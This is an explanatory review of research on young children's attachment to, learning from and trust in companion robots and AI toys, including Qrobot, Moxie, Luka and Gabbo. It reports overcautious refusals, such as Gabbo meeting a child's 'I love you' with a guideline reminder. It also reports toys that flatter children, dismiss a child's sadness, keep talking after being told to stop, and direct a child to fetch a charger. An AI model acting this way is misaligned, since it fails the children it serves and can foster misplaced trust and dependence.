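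Nearly all the children said they liked Green, and 87.5% called it their friend. Some also retold its stories. After Green told one about animals playing hide-and-seek, a child told a version with "a squirrel named, Squirrel, a turtle named Turtle and a rabbit named Rabbit". Children also tended to use Green's phrase "See you later, alligator!" more often in later sessions.

Kory-Westlund and Breazeal measured rapport by how closely a child's use of small words such as "the", "and" and "but" matched the robot's. Adults who get on well tend to match each other this way without noticing. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the children averaged about 0.70. The researchers also counted how many of Green's phrases the children used in their own stories, and tested the children on 24 words Green had used.

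Children who had more rapport with the robot copied more of its phrases (the correlation was 0.67 in the first four sessions and 0.73 in the last four). Their rapport was not significantly related to how many words they knew at the end. Children who copied more tended to know more words (a correlation of 0.51, p = 0.052), but this was not significant by the standard Kory-Westlund and Breazeal had set. Because they had run many tests, they counted only results below 0.011 as significant.

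It is tempting to read this as a chain in which liking the robot leads a child to copy it, and copying teaches her words. The study can't establish that, for several reasons:

- Nobody varied rapport, so something else could explain both rapport and copying. A child who is good with language may find it easier to match a speaker's style, repeat whole phrases and learn words.
- The researchers calculated rapport and copying from the same stories. A child who retells Green's story will pick up some of its small words along with its phrases, which raises both scores.
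- The correlations with vocabulary use the children's final scores, not their improvement. Children already knew 13.4 of the 24 words on average before they met Green, so a high score at the end may reflect what a child knew at the start.

The researchers varied how hard the stories were in the last four sessions, when 12 children heard stories matched to their language ability and five heard stories that weren't. The matched group learned 6.9 new words on average and the other group 2.5. This is a better test because the researchers assigned the children to groups at random, while trying to balance their ability. But the smaller group included only one boy, and the word counts cover all eight sessions, though the stories only differed in the last four. Average rapport ended at 0.71 in both groups, up from 0.66 in the matched group and down from 0.74 in the other.

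### A storytelling robot that writes its own stories

Hero and Green could only say what people had written for them. ELLA, a robot from Johns Hopkins University, uses language models to write stories and answer children as they talk. In *ELLA* (2026), Antony, Cao and colleagues tested the robot with ten children aged four to six, who each had it at home for eight days.

Parents chose four words for their child to learn and listed things the child liked. A language model then used these to write short stories, such as one about a pink axolotl with "gumption". ELLA could tell up to four stories a day and asked questions after each one. The researchers checked every story before the trial, but ELLA generated its replies to the children as they talked, with software to filter out unsafe ones.

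The children used ELLA on an average of 5.9 of the eight days and heard between four and 30 stories each. According to picture tests given before and after, they learned an average of 2.6 of their four words. There was no comparison group, and the parents, who had picked the words, could also use them at home. Some of the learning may therefore have come from parents, though if the robot prompted them to use the words, their help was arguably part of how it works.

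According to the parents' diaries, children started only 16 sessions themselves, while parents suggested 34 and another 19 were part of a routine. Most sessions had a parent or sibling present. Eight of the nine children who answered said they liked or loved ELLA. But within eight days, some parents noticed their child's excitement slowly fading as the words and the pattern of the stories became familiar.

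The exception was Andrew, aged four, who said ELLA "doesn't want to talk to me". One day the robot had misheard his request for another story and stopped, and he took this as rejection. When another child, Sarah, fetched her own toy axolotl and held it up for ELLA to see, the robot replied that it could see she was thinking about gumption.

Such failures may matter more for a companion than for a tutor, because a friend should notice when you show it something. ELLA also sometimes told children they were wrong when they were right, especially in noisy rooms. Families adapted by hushing siblings or moving the robot to a quieter room, and the children learned to speak more slowly and clearly.

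Antony and colleagues didn't compare versions of ELLA with and without a memory, and the information about the children's interests came from their parents, not from earlier conversations. The trial shows that a robot running on current language models can work in an ordinary home for a week, but it provides very little evidence about what happens after a child has known one for months.

### What memory seems to change, and what remains unmeasured

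The best evidence on memory is still Ligthart and colleagues' study of 46 children. It suggests that memory can help a robot keep a child's interest after the novelty wears off, and can slow the loss of closeness. Both effects appeared only in the last session, so it is unclear whether they would grow, level off or disappear after another two months.

A companion's memory might also affect whether children believe the facts it tells them, though Ligthart and colleagues did not test this. In the experiments on selective trust, children believed informants who had been right about things the children already knew. A toy that regularly recalls details such as a dog's name or a favourite colour is right in the same way. The child might then trust what it says about octopuses, even though remembering personal details is no evidence of knowing about animals. Mistakes could also reduce trust, since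 children quickly notice when a toy gets their own details wrong.

None of these studies followed a child for more than about ten weeks, and the robot that could converse most freely stayed for only eight days. A family could keep a companion toy for years. Testers can simulate long use with software that plays the child, but this shows how the companion changes, not how a real child does.

Children also change a lot in that time. In Corriveau and Harris's study, five-year-olds were much quicker than four-year-olds to stop believing a familiar teacher who made mistakes. A child's trust in her toy might therefore fall over a year simply because she is older, even if the toy is designed to be convincing. If she feels less close to it, she may have become bored with it or made friends at school.

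These studies also do not establish whether playing with a robot helps or harms children's interactions with other people. They provide almost no evidence about attachment in the strict sense. None of the researchers recorded whether a child used the robot as a safe haven or a secure base. Distress at separation is easier to observe, because most studies end with the robot being taken away.

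## What happens when a companion robot is taken away

Researchers usually stop collecting data around the time they take the robot back, so they rarely see how a child gets on without it. In one recent trial, researchers deliberately removed the robot and kept collecting data. A company's collapse effectively took robots away from many families, with no researchers present.

### A trial that removed the robot

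*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine in China. All of them already had a Qrobot at home. This desktop robot, shaped like the penguin mascot of the messaging service QQ, responds to spoken commands, tells stories, plays music and runs quizzes, including some about naming the feelings in a picture. No child had used it for more than three months when the trial began.

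After a first round of tests, the researchers randomly assigned 20 families to keep using the robot as usual and 20 to store it out of the child's sight and reach for eight weeks. They repeated the tests after four and eight weeks. By the end, they had usable results for 19 children who kept the robot and 18 who went without it.

Guardians filled in questionnaires about the children's social motivation (how much a child seeks out and enjoys company), empathy and anxiety. The children answered questions about their own anxiety and low mood. They also took a 28-item test in which they judged what people were feeling from photographs of their eyes.

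The table gives average scores at the start, after four weeks and after eight. Higher scores are better on the first three measures and worse on the two anxiety measures. The effect size is the difference between the groups at eight weeks, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

| Measure | Kept the robot | Gave it up | Effect size (95% confidence interval) | Better result |
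|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (guardian) | 35.1, 32.3, 30.2 | 32.8, 35.7, 41.2 | 1.75 (0.99 to 2.51) | Gave it up |
| Reading emotions from eyes (child's test) | 13.8, 13.6, 13.3 | 13.8, 14.9, 16.6 | 1.08 (0.39 to 1.77) | Gave it up |
| Empathy (guardian) | 37.4, 36.2, 34.9 | 34.8, 37.3, 40.6 | 0.90 (0.22 to 1.57) | Gave it up |
| Anxiety (guardian) | 37.8, 35.4, 32.6 | 40.4, 39.1, 40.2 | 0.92 (0.24 to 1.59) | Kept it |
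| Anxiety and low mood (child) | 64.0, 45.6, 40.2 | 69.2, 67.7, 68.8 | 2.30 (1.47 to 3.13) | Kept it |

Children who kept the robot ended up calmer than those who gave it up, but less interested in people and worse at reading them. Guardians' accounts were consistent with the scores. One boy who gave up his robot started bringing picture books to his parents in the third week and asking his mother to read. Another boy, who kept his robot, could name emotions correctly when it asked, but his guardian said he often seemed "confused or indifferent" when his little sister cried.

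### Why a robot's absence tests transfer

People who design robots for autistic children often hope that a child will practise social skills with a patient, predictable robot and then use them with people, which is called transfer. Transfer is hard to see while the robot is present, because a child who takes turns well with it may not have learned to do so with people. It is easier to see once the robot is gone, because the child can then show those skills only with people.

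Children who kept Qrobot did worse on all three social measures than those who lost it, even though they gave it an average of 98 out of 100 on an ease-of-use questionnaire. Meng and colleagues reason that if the robot were preparing children for human company, those who kept it should have done at least as well. They suggest a "comfort trap", in which a partner that is always available and predictable gives the child less reason to practise with people, who are not always available or predictable. They did not measure this effect and offer it as an interpretation.

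The trial is a better test of whether a robot hinders children than of whether it teaches them anything, because it had no group of children who had never owned a Qrobot. The children who gave theirs up may have learned skills from it and then tried them out with their families, or the robot may have taught them nothing and just taken up their time. In either case, their scores would have risen after they gave it up.

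The missing group also makes the anxiety results harder to interpret. Families who kept the robot were meant to change nothing, yet their children's own anxiety scores fell by more than a quarter in the first four weeks. The trial can't show whether the robot's benefits were still building up, or whether scores would have fallen in both groups anyway and losing the robot cancelled out the improvement.

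### How far to trust the result

These effects are very large for eight weeks without a toy, and several things could have inflated them. Every guardian knew which group the child was in, and those who had hidden a robot for a study of social skills were probably looking for signs of those skills. Three of the five measures depend on these guardians' opinions.

The eyes test best protects against this problem, because its answers are right or wrong regardless of what the guardian hopes. Its results also favoured removal, by about three items out of 28. The children took the same test three times, but practice should have helped both groups equally. More seriously, matching feelings to photographs may have little to do with noticing that your sister is upset.

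The trial can't show that the robot displaced time with people, because Qrobot keeps no log of its use and the families kept no diaries of how the children spent their time. According to the guardians, 16 of the 19 children who kept the robot used it every day or nearly every day. When the robot was taken away, 11 of the 18 guardians said they did more with the child, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine said the child spent more time on a tablet or watching television.

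That extra attention could account for much of the social improvement. Parents can read to a child more often without taking the robot away, so it matters whether the robot's absence or the parent's attention caused the improvement. A third group that kept the robot and added the shared activities would help separate the two effects.

The groups were also small enough to differ by chance. Children who gave up the robot had a longer history of autism on average (20.8 months against 15.2), and may have had more help with social skills before the trial. Adjusting for this difference and for age did not change the main conclusions, but with only 37 children the size of each effect remains very uncertain, and the effect on empathy, for example, could be slight or very large.

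The findings may well not apply to other children. An autistic child who finds people's unpredictability especially tiring may be more likely to choose a predictable robot over people than a child who finds company easy. The findings also do not show that robots are useless in autism therapy. HealthDay (2026) describes a trial by Daniel David and colleagues with 69 autistic children, in which 12 sessions of robot-assisted therapy in a clinic worked as well as conventional treatment. Qrobot's families, by contrast, used it however they liked.

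### The end of Moxie

Moxie was a robot about a foot tall that the US company Embodied made for children aged 5 to 10. It played games, told jokes and chatted with children about their interests and feelings. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. The company expected the robots, which had sold for $799, to stop working within days.

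Moxie depended on Embodied's servers for nearly everything. Embodied told customers in its *Closing FAQs* that none of the robot's interactive or learning functions would work offline. Repairs, warranties and the app for parents would end as well. The company offered no refunds, though it hoped to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days if it sold its assets. Its terms of service allowed it to stop the service at any time without notice. The company included a letter from the "Global Robotics Lab" to help parents break the news to their children.

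Videos of the children's reactions soon spread. Aftermath described children and adults on TikTok crying and asking Moxie what was going to happen. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* recounts a video in which a father tells his grieving daughter that the company has run out of money and that she should play with Moxie "as much as you can". Sara Harrison's feature for MIT Technology Review, excerpted in Longreads (2026), quotes a child wailing "I don't want her to leave" and a parent who wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed."

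Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed Embodied's messages and owners' posts. They concluded that the company had left parents to handle the children's feelings, the technical problems and the explaining. They point out that companies carefully design a child's first meeting with a robot but give much less thought to the last one.

Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that, according to Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, owners had offered to pay far higher subscriptions to keep the robot working, and some had proposed buying the company. Others asked Embodied to release the software. The company had told customers that its cloud services could not be replicated locally, but Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots* reported later that month that former staff were building a replacement, OpenMoxie, which owners could run on their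 own computers.

OpenMoxie came out before the servers shut down, but it required some technical skill. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install an update and then set up the server themselves. The company provided no support and referred questions to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. The servers stopped on 30 January 2025, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, which notes that many owners may have missed the update or found the setup too hard. For owners who completed the setup, daily missions and reading are among the activities that still work, according to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, but some newer activities have problems.

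A new company, Moxie Robots, says it has since acquired the rights to the robot, though this has not been independently confirmed. It also says it received none of Embodied's data. That protects the family's privacy, but it also means a revived Moxie will not remember the child who saw it as a friend, or their conversations.

### Whether the shutdown harmed children

The children in the videos were obviously upset, but it is unknown how many other children were, or for how long. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in August 2025 and narrowed 280 results to 11 separate videos about the shutdown. Moxie had reached tens of thousands of US families, and parents have little reason to film a child who isn't upset by the news.

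Yang and colleagues chose four clips of distressed children and showed them to 72 American adults. The adults most often held the company responsible, though they also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether companies should have to keep companion robots running. The study is useful for understanding what the public thinks companies owe children, but it did not measure the children.

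The girl whose father told her to keep playing and the children who asked the robot what would happen next still had a working Moxie when they were filmed. They were reacting to the news, often from an adult who was also upset, that they would soon lose a friend. Their distress was real, but it was different from missing the robot a month later.

It is hard to tell how deep a loss is from the language people use to mourn it. For *Death of a Robot*, researchers collected tweets about the deaths of people, animals, robots and other objects. The robots included the Mars rover Opportunity, which none of its mourners had lived with. The researchers removed the identifying details and asked participants which kind of death each tweet was about. Participants thought most of the tweets were about people.

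To measure harm, researchers would need to record children's sleep, behavior or feelings before and after the shutdown and compare them with those of similar children who kept their robots. Nobody seems to have done this for Moxie. The closest study is the Qrobot trial, in which the children who lost their robot were, on average, no more anxious after eight weeks than at the start, but more anxious than the children who had kept theirs.

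Guardians in that trial generally said the children adjusted quickly. One said that a boy asked a few times where the robot had gone and "adapted after about a week". The first follow-up tests came after four weeks, so the scores would not have shown whether children were miserable for the first few days.

The Qrobot children's quick recovery is a poor guide to how the Moxie children fared, because Moxie's owners faced a harder situation. The Qrobot families had volunteered, the researchers had advised them on how to deal with disappointment, and they could get the robot out again after eight weeks. Embodied told Moxie's owners to expect the robot to stop working within days and could not promise that it would ever work again. The servers ran for about seven more weeks, but families could not have known that at the start. Some of their children may also have had the robot for years.

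### Robots that children outgrow

Sometimes a child loses interest in a robot long before it stops working. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) revisited 19 families in the Toronto area who had bought a robot called Luka four years earlier, when their children were aged three to six. Luka reads picture books aloud and has a screen with expressive eyes. The children were now seven to ten and too old for its books, but 18 of the families still had the robot. The other family had given it to a cousin's child.

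The children's use of Luka had fallen sharply after the first year, but their affection had declined less. Eight children called Luka a friend or part of the family. Nine-year-old Lucas compared it to a little brother and said, "I know he's a robot, but I would feel sad if he was gone." Ten children speculated that it had feelings or got lonely, usually with an embarrassed laugh. Similarly, in the Cozmo study, many children kept attributing a mind to the robot after they had largely stopped playing with it.

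One family let the robot's battery run down completely, and nine-year-old Ethan cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" He was relieved when the robot started up again, and his parents kept it charged from then on. A flat battery can thus upset a child much like the children in the Moxie videos, so Ethan's reaction alone would not show whether the loss was temporary or permanent. With a flat battery, the robot is fine and the distress lasts minutes.

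Keeping a robot for four years is weaker evidence of attachment than it sounds, because people also keep old phones they no longer use. Eleven families valued Luka as a souvenir of the child's early years, and some had found new uses for it, such as playing music. One parent said throwing it out would feel wrong, "like throwing away a gift". Zhao and McEwen also asked directly about attachment, which may have encouraged families to talk in those terms.

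Unlike families with Moxie, the Luka families could decide for themselves when to stop using the robot. A child could ignore it for months, get it out on a bad day, and put it back. Families can lose that choice when a robot depends on its maker's servers, because the servers may be shut down. Ordinary toys rarely have this problem, since a child can keep playing with a teddy bear after its manufacturer goes bankrupt.

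### What separation reveals about attachment

Taking a companion robot away mainly tests one of the four criteria for attachment, which is distress that a substitute can't easily relieve. Crying alone doesn't meet this criterion, because children also cry when a parent takes away a tablet. If another toy or a trip to the playground soon comforts the child, she has lost something she enjoyed rather than something she was attached to.

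By this standard, the Qrobot trial shows little sign of attachment in most of the children. They reportedly adjusted fairly quickly, with parents and screens taking the robot's place. A child who stops asking for the robot may still miss it, though. Bowlby and his colleague James Robertson observed young children in hospital who protested at being away from their parents, then became quiet and withdrawn, which staff could mistake for settling in. But the children without a Qrobot seem to have become more sociable, which looks much more like real adjustment.

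The other criteria are harder to judge from a separation. A child who asks where the robot is, or searches for it, may be seeking closeness to it or may just want to play. To learn whether the robot was a safe haven or a secure base, researchers would need to watch the child before it is taken away, especially when she is frightened or somewhere new.

The clearest hint of a robot serving as a safe haven comes from ordinary use, when eight-year-old Ella, who was anxious about the dark, took Luka to her room for a story or soft music. According to her mother, Ella said it made her feel as if someone was there. A recorded story might have worked just as well, and nobody tested whether she needed this particular robot. Ethan's distress over the flat battery suggests something different, because he was worried about Luka rather than looking to it for comfort.

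Researchers could collect much better evidence at little extra cost when a robot's withdrawal is planned. Parents could keep a diary for the two weeks before and after the robot leaves, recording whom or what the child turns to when she is hurt, frightened or unable to sleep. Researchers could then offer some children an identical robot without the old one's memories. A child who accepts it straight away probably wanted a robot of that kind, while a child who is upset that it doesn't know her misses her old robot as a friend.

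## Young children playing with the AI toy Gabbo

Most of the robots in the long studies could only say lines written in advance. Gabbo, a soft toy from the company Curio, uses a language model to generate its replies as the child talks. In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of Cambridge's Faculty of Education released the first findings of a year-long project in which 14 children aged three to five played with Gabbo. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the project, in which researchers also asked parents and early-years educators about their hopes and fears for such toys.

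### What the researchers did

The Cambridge team had almost no earlier research to build on. Their review, *A scoping review of children’s play with GenAI toys*, searched four databases and kept seven of 346 results, all studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under. Spichak (2026) reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that all seven dated from 2019 to 2022, before today's chatbots became widespread. The only toy studied that families could buy was Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud.

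The team then surveyed early-years educators, 69% of whom said the sector needed more guidance. Nearly half did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children. According to a summary by AcademicJobs, 39 people answered, so these figures would represent about 27 and 19 people. The researchers followed up with focus groups and workshops, which included 19 leaders of children's charities.

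The play sessions took place at children's centres in highly disadvantaged areas of London. They lasted 6 to 15 minutes, according to AcademicJobs. The researchers filmed each child playing with Gabbo, then interviewed the child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help them talk. They kept the study small so that they could look closely at how each child played.

CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge AI centre that Gibson co-directs, calls this the first systematic study of how such toys influence development in under-fives. That description is generous, because the play sessions recorded how children got on with a new toy for a few minutes, and following a child's development would take months or years.

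### Three replies that went wrong

One five-year-old told Gabbo that she loved it. The toy gave her a "friendly reminder" to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided" and asked how she would like to proceed. According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), the researchers objected that a child couldn't be expected to understand the wording, and that the toy never explained why the subject was off limits.

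Gibson told Dezeen that this may have been overcompensation, where a sensible safety rule produces a bad answer. She doesn't think a toy should say it loves a child back. She suggested it could say that was sweet, explain that it is just a toy without feelings like the child's, and add "you can give me a hug", though she would want to test this with families first. Her answer is both honest about the toy and kind to the child, unlike Gabbo's reply or Bondu's claim to be "real as your friend".

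In the second exchange, a three-year-old said, "I'm sad." Gabbo misheard this as "you're sad", which partly explains its reply: "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." It then asked what they should talk about next. The researchers think this may have signalled to the boy that his sadness was unimportant. Goodacre worries more broadly that children will tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and get comfort from neither.

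The failure started with speech recognition, so a language model that responded better to sadness would still have given the wrong answer. But the toy could have checked whom the boy meant, and a parent who misheard him would probably have looked at his face.

In the third exchange, a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present. "I can't open the present," it replied, and changed the subject. In a similar exchange described by Spichak, a child told Gabbo it was time to go to sleep, and Gabbo said that it did not sleep. The researchers concluded that the toy is poor at pretend play, which they consider essential at this age.

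Both of those replies were true, and both spoiled the game. A silent teddy bear works better because the child can decide that it is thrilled with the present. Gabbo would not pretend to open a box, yet it claimed to be happy, which a three-year-old might well take seriously. Designing the toy to make clearer that it is a machine would stop it from claiming feelings, but it could spoil more games unless the toy could also detect when a child was playing.

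Gabbo also had trouble when other people joined in. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the team's preprint on the play sessions, reports that the children wanted to include others in their play, but the toy sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. It sometimes didn't respond when the children interrupted, and several became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening. This complicates the usual advice that parents should join in, since a second voice seems to confuse the toy.

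These exchanges are the most striking from 14 sessions, so they are a poor guide to how often Gabbo replied sensibly. But they show that a toy already on sale could fail in these ways within minutes.

### Affection that may be pretend

The children were affectionate towards Gabbo all the same. They hugged and kissed it, some said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautioned that this might just reflect children's vivid imaginations. She also thought children could form an unhealthy relationship with a toy that, in one educator's words, "they think loves them back, but doesn't".

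Hide-and-seek shows why it is hard to tell whether a child is pretending. Children play it with teddy bears, doing the bear's part themselves. But a child who has just had a conversation with Gabbo might believe that it could come and look for her. Seeing what she did next would help. If she carried the toy around the room to "search", she was pretending, whereas a child who stayed behind the sofa waiting for it probably wasn't.

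The preprint also mentions that the children were curious about what the toy could perceive. A child doesn't need to ask what an imaginary companion can see, because she decides that herself. The children's curiosity suggests that they hadn't yet made up their minds about Gabbo.

### Hopes for language

Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children develop communication skills. Some parents were enthusiastic, and one said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, the team's preprint on its consultation with the early-years sector, found that educators could see a role for the toys in language and communication but thought it inappropriate for them to act as friends. The educators also feared that any benefits would go only to families who could afford the toys.

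These hopes have some basis. A talking toy gives a child a reason to speak and answers as often as she likes. Children who spent eight days with the storytelling robot ELLA learned some of their target words, though the study had no comparison group. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who works on early language, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier with a social robot, but that they still need to be able to read in front of people.

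The Gabbo sessions were far too short to test whether the toy improves children's language, but they showed that it was weak at several things a good conversation partner does, such as listening, stopping when interrupted and identifying who is speaking.

Keeping the language practice while dropping the friendship may also be harder than educators hope. In Calvert and colleagues' maths studies, children who felt closer to a talking character did better. If the closeness helped them learn, a toy designed not to act like a friend might teach them less, though a toy can be warm without telling a child that it loves her.

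### Older children meeting AI toys

Older children can say more about what they think a toy is. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok, to eight children aged 6 to 11. The children belonged to a group that regularly designs technology with adult researchers, so they were probably more used to criticising technology than most children. They also finished comic strips that broke off at an awkward moment, such as when a toy repeated a child's secret in front of her family.

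Xiao and colleagues' workshop is a useful contrast because the children made talking versions of their own toys and decided what the toys were like.

| | Gabbo study | Dangol and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 14, aged 3 to 5 | 8, aged 6 to 11 | 76, aged 7 to 9 |
| Toy | Gabbo | Gabbo, Grem and Grok | The child's own toy, on a computer |
| Who chose its character | The company | The company | The child |
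| Time | 6 to 15 minutes | Two sessions, each with a 45-minute activity | Two weeks of lessons |
| Setting | Children's centre | Small groups with an adult researcher | Summer school, with a teacher |

The children in Dangol and colleagues' study started by asking the toys about their names, birthdays and favourite colours, as they might ask a new classmate. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one of them, Ivy (all names are pseudonyms), hugged it. Logan announced that they now knew three things about it, and Ivy corrected him: "We know four things about it. It doesn't know Taylor Swift." She also asked Gabbo for its phone number and was disappointed that it didn't have one.

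The children never settled on what kind of thing an AI toy was. They asked permission before asking a toy a question, but also suggested giving it a timeout. Elias told one that he was in college and it was in pre-K, and at another point dismissed it as "fake". Logan found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12", apparently because it was a stuffed animal doing the arithmetic and not a calculator.

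When the children in Xiao and colleagues' study designed toys themselves, they mostly asked for a kind character. Of 71 designs, 48 included words like "friendly" or "caring", and 41 included rules against rudeness, such as not saying bad words. Children rarely mentioned intelligence or knowledge. The most common job, in 29 designs, was helping or looking after people, including with homework and chores. Another 16 toys were mainly for company or emotional support.

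Once the toys could talk, however, the same children quizzed them. They tested what a toy knew in 496 messages and asked who it was in 511. Fewer messages, from 24 of the 68 children with chat logs, were about their relationship with the toy, such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?" One child asked whether the toy loved her, then whether it loved Katie, then Ava, which was a good test because a "yes" means less if the toy says it to everyone.

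### When children tested the toys

One reason children tested the toys in Dangol and colleagues' sessions was that the toys seemed clever. Joon gave Grok harder and harder sums until he reached "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5", and he cheered when the toy said it wasn't sure what he was asking.

The toy also agreed too readily. When Elias said, "I'm smarter than you," it told him he was really smart. He and his partner then asked whether it had chocolate on its face, and it did not detect that they were making fun of it. Logan asked the toy whether it was evil. When it said it was fun, he replied, "Is that what an evil person would say?" and the toy answered, "You got me there."

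In the University of Washington's account of the study, Dangol warns parents that AI toys may flatter children excessively or manipulate them into attachment. Flattery didn't win Elias over, but he was playing with another child and enjoying an audience, and he might have reacted differently alone. A four-year-old might also be pleased to hear that she is smart.

Children were most frustrated when the toy wouldn't stop talking. The researchers had told them to say "go to sleep" to end a conversation. Elias tried "Go to bed" and then "can you go to bed for like two seconds", but the toy kept suggesting things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The phrase "go to sleep" is also a poor choice because children put the toy to bed in their games and could switch it off by accident.

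Some of the children became unpleasant to the toys, calling them "ugly" and "dumb", and Ivy joked about throwing one in the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. Dangol and colleagues worry that a toy that never objects may teach children that this behaviour is acceptable. The children may also have been rude because they had concluded that the toys couldn't be hurt, and children have long mistreated dolls. The study didn't look at how the children treated people afterwards.

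In Xiao and colleagues' workshop, children often tested whether a toy would stick to what they had told it. One child named her toy Mia and asked its name the next day, and the toy answered correctly. Another built up a full name, "Stitch Hawaii McCauley", and asked the toy to repeat it. In all 12 episodes in which a toy misunderstood a child or refused a request, the child persisted. When one toy said it couldn't make a child happy, the child replied, "listen yes you can."

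The workshop's toys ran on a small language model with about three billion parameters, so better models would probably forget fewer names. That would give children fewer obvious reasons to doubt what a toy says.

### When children believed them

Neither team regularly asked children whether they believed what a toy had just said, so we have to infer belief from what the children did. In Dangol and colleagues' sessions, the children seemed most ready to accept what the toys said about themselves. When Grem said it couldn't draw, Logan wrote "He cannot draw" on a sticky note. When Grok gave its birthday as 28 August, Joon asked about its friends' birthdays.

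This is a sensible way to treat people, who usually know their own birthdays. But when a toy gives its birthday or says it is happy, a scriptwriter may have chosen the answer or the language model may have just invented it, and the child can't tell which.

Children in Xiao and colleagues' workshop could challenge a toy about a story they had read. When one toy wrongly denied that the Very Hungry Caterpillar had eaten on Thursday, one child wrote, "you're lying ... tell me the truth".

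But children sometimes go along with a toy without believing it. One child had given a toy shark a job at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When the shark said it was at work with Mr. Krabs, the child asked for a burger and asked where Mr. Krabs was and whether the shark was off work yet. The child was surely playing, and Joon may have been too when he asked about the birthdays.

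The comics give some idea of what might make children stop trusting a toy's goodwill. After a toy in one comic gave away a secret, Elias drew himself throwing the toy in the bin. Ivy wanted an apology, left the toy alone in the playroom and decided not to tell it any more secrets. In another comic, a toy forgot a child's friends and asked for $4.99 a month to extend its memory. Sofia accepted its explanation but haggled over the price. The children were imagining how they would react to made-up toys, and a child might be more forgiving of a toy she had owned for a year.

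### What a first meeting can't show about attachment

The Gabbo sessions were very unlikely to reveal attachment even if it existed. A parent was close by, so a frightened child would have had someone better to go to, and the researchers didn't test how children coped without the toy. The boy who said he was sad came closest to using Gabbo as a safe haven, but he may only have been telling it how he felt. The toy didn't comfort him, so the exchange can't show whether it could have.

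Hugs and declarations of love at a first meeting also come when a toy is most exciting, and in the Cozmo study some children's first impressions faded within a month. A child who says "I love you" to a toy she met ten minutes ago may say it to many things. The same words would be stronger evidence of attachment if she said them months later, after fetching the toy because she was upset.

Frustration at a first meeting is also a poor guide to later attachment. A child who finds Gabbo annoying may stop playing with it, or may learn how to talk to it and grow fond of it. The Cambridge researchers and Dangol et al. both call for studies that follow children over time.

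Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe Gremmy, an AI toy that told a five-year-old to find its charger. Their story at least took place over several days, and one of them watched it happen. They were unsettled that the toy never suggested asking a parent. They stress that this is "only one family's experience", and their account gives no sign that the boy was harmed.

In the story, a child acts on a toy's instruction, which neither the Gabbo study nor the two studies of older children set out to test. But the boy may have looked for the charger because he thought he should do as the toy said, because he wanted to look after it, or just because he wanted to keep playing. A researcher could separate these motives by having a toy ask for something harmless that neither helps it nor continues the game, such as moving a cushion to another chair. A child who did it anyway would be giving the toy's instructions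 some authority.

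## Tests of AI companions over long use

The children in the Cambridge study played with Gabbo for only a few minutes. Recording what a companion says to real children over long use would take months and would be hard to justify if the companion might be unsafe. Some researchers therefore use software to simulate a child. Others buy toys and talk to them for up to an hour.

### A month with a simulated child

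Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulated 30 days of conversation between a young user and a companion. Their framework, released in June 2026, is called Theater-Stage-Judge. Theater supplies the scenes and memories, Stage simulates the user, and Judge scores the companion's replies. Each simulated day has four steps:

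1. A language model drafts three possible scenes from a library of situations. Some are ordinary, and others are meant to draw out a risky reply.
2. The software picks one of the scenes.
3. A second model plays the user and talks to the companion for up to seven turns.
4. The software summarises the conversation and updates the user's psychological state. The next day, it gives the companion and the simulated user the three most relevant memories.

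The psychological state is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for things like separation anxiety. Each can change by at most 0.2 a day, so a user whose separation anxiety starts at 0.3 needs at least four days to reach 1. Another model turns these numbers into an inner monologue, which guides how the user talks.

The state also affects which scene comes next. The three scenes race towards a threshold, with some random noise, and the first to reach it is chosen. Half the time, a scene's speed is 0.5 + 1.5 × (*e* − *r*), where *e* is its emotional pull on the user and *r* is the user's restraint. A scene with a pull of 0.8 and a restraint of 0.3 has a speed of 1.25, so it will usually beat one with a pull of 0.4 and a restraint of 0.5, which has a speed of 0.35. The other half of the time, the speeds are random, so that the story doesn't become too predictable.

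Shen and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and MiniMax-M2.5. They defined 24 risks, six for each of four age groups between 3 and 29, and created users with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability for each risk. The test included 432 trials (6 × 24 × 3) and covered 12,960 simulated days. The models stayed the same throughout, so the companions could adapt only through stored memories.

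The Judge, also a language model, scores each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent), with 3 meaning safe. One risk is that a young child will mistake the companion for a living thing. If a child feeds it a pretend hamburger, the companion gets a 1 for saying the hamburger was delicious and a 3 for thanking the child and explaining that it is a robot and runs on electricity. But the child may just be playing, so a companion can score lower under this rule for joining in the game than for spoiling it.

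### Low scores for trust and dependence

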